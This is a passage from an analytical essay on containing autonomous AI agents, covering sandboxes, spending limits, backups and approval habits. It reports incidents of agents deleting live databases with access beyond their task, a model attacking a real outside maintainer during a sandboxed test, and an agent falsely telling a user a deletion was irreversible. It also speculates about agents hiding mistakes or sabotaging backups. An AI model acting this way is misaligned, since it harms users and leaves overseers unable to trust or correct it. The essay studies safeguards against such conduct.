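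Spending limits work well for purchases but poorly for most other harms. An agent with a £500 prepaid card can't overspend, but it can still delete a database, which costs nothing. The limit also has to apply before the money is spent. If an agent starts 200 rented servers at £3 an hour each, and the company's spending figures update every eight hours, the agent can run up £4,800 before a £1,000 limit takes effect. Several agents also need to share one limit, as the copies of the isolation software do.

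A separate environment is supposed to keep what happens inside it from affecting anything outside. The developer's test folder did not do this, and neither did the environment that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used for a test in July 2026. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access during the test, acted against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

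Resetting the institute's own computers would not have undone anything the agent did to outsiders, and the maintainer had not agreed to take part. When the institute repeated the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often, even though it often judged attacking to be harmful when asked separately. Testers therefore have to control which computers a model can reach, because they cannot rely on it to hold back when it knows that outsiders are real.

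### What cyber defence does not prepare us for

Automated cyber defence is the best available precedent for letting software act alone, but general-purpose agents differ from it in several ways. Some of the problems caused by these differences have already happened, while others are still conjecture.

Open-ended tasks, which Microsoft Defender does not take on, are already causing trouble. PocketOS's agent started with a routine test job and ended up using a token from an unrelated file to delete the live database. Crane could not have listed this as an action that needed his approval, because he didn't know the agent could do it.

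Agents have also given false accounts of what they did, as in *AgentAbstain*'s tests. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin said that an agent made by the company Replit had deleted a live database and then told him, wrongly, that the deletion couldn't be rolled back. If he had believed it, he might never have recovered the data. These cases don't establish that an agent deliberately hid a real accident to avoid correction, so that remains a conjecture. By contrast, the agent that deleted 48,000 files told the developer at once that it had broken something.

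An agent that hid a mistake could make it permanent, because mistakes can be undone only for a limited time. On Railway's schedule, every useful backup would expire within three months, even if the agent never touched them. In both the PocketOS case and the developer's, agents damaged the means of recovery directly, but apparently by accident. No case here shows an agent sabotaging backups to stop people from reversing its actions. Keeping at least one copy where the agent has no permission to reach it protects against both accident and sabotage.

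Many copies of ordinary software have failed together, as in the CrowdStrike failure, but a failure of AI agents on anything like that scale is still conjecture. Thousands of companies use the same few models, so one flawed update, or one misleading page of instructions that many agents read, could lead them all to run the same bad command.

When many companies need help at once, each might have a good backup and still wait a long time for recovery. Suppose a recovery takes four hours of an expert's time, and a hosting company has ten experts on duty around the clock. They can rescue 120 customers in 48 hours. If the backups expire by then, customers still waiting can't be restored from them. An undo button that customers can press themselves avoids this queue, so it is far more useful in a mass failure than when only one database needs rescuing.

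People might also be able to reverse each step an agent takes but not the combined result. Suppose a small company lets an agent handle its invoices. The agent moves the records into a format that suits it, the company cancels its old accounting software, and a year later the only clerk who knew the old system leaves. The company could easily have gone back in the first few months, but after the clerk leaves it can't manage without the agent. The "irreversibility budget" described earlier would not catch this, because each step would score close to zero.

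Crane writes that some of PocketOS's customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us", so people clearly do become this dependent on ordinary software. Agents will probably create the same dependence through many small steps, though this is conjecture. A company can check by working without the agent for a day every few months, and finding that nobody is willing to try would also suggest dependence.

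The 93% acceptance rate for Claude Code's prompts is partial evidence that people approve actions by habit. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that their research does not establish that users approve actions appropriately. The PocketOS deletion is not evidence either way, because Railway did not ask anyone to confirm it. Prisma says its older software would offer to reset a database, and a user who typed "y" would lose all the data. Someone who types "y" 50 times a week to reset test databases will probably also type it when the tool is connected to the real database.

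Cyber defence analysts also tire of alerts, but they see the same few kinds of request repeatedly and can learn what a bad one looks like. A user who supervises a general-purpose agent may be asked to approve deleting a folder, then changing a contract, then installing a program, and may not be qualified to judge all of them.

### The case for narrow tasks

A defender of Premise 2 can reply that most of these problems come from giving agents open-ended tasks and broad permissions, and that narrow tasks can still meet both conditions.

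Suppose an agent files invoices. It can read them from one folder and save renamed copies in another, but it can't delete anything, send messages or make payments. Separate software stops it after 300 invoices a day. The company keeps a backup that the agent can't reach, and every month a clerk restores a few files to check that the backup works.

If the agent misfiles all 300 invoices, the clerk still has the originals and can run the job again. If the agent wrongly reports success, the storage system's own log will show what it did. If the same failure hits every company that uses the model, each one loses a day's filing and can recover without outside help. Nobody has to approve each invoice, which avoids the habit of approving them without looking. The clerk does have to notice misfiled invoices before they fall due, because a late payment could cost the company money or damage its relationship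 with a supplier.

This reply seems right for narrow tasks, but tasks rarely stay narrow. The developer's agent had completed ten jobs without trouble before the eleventh, and people are tempted to hand over more after a record like that. PocketOS's token had very broad powers despite its narrow purpose, and nobody noticed until an agent used them. An operator who widens a task therefore has to work out the worst case again, even if the agent has never made a mistake.

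Narrowness also makes an agent less useful, because much of its value is in handling jobs that nobody has broken into small pieces. One compromise is to let the agent work freely on a copy and have a person review the result before it replaces the original. Railway's "staged changes" work like this, letting users review a batch of changes before any of them takes effect. A programmer can do the same with code, as long as the copy has no links back to the original. The approach is much less useful for an agent that negotiates with suppliers or answers customers, because those people respond to each message as it arrives.
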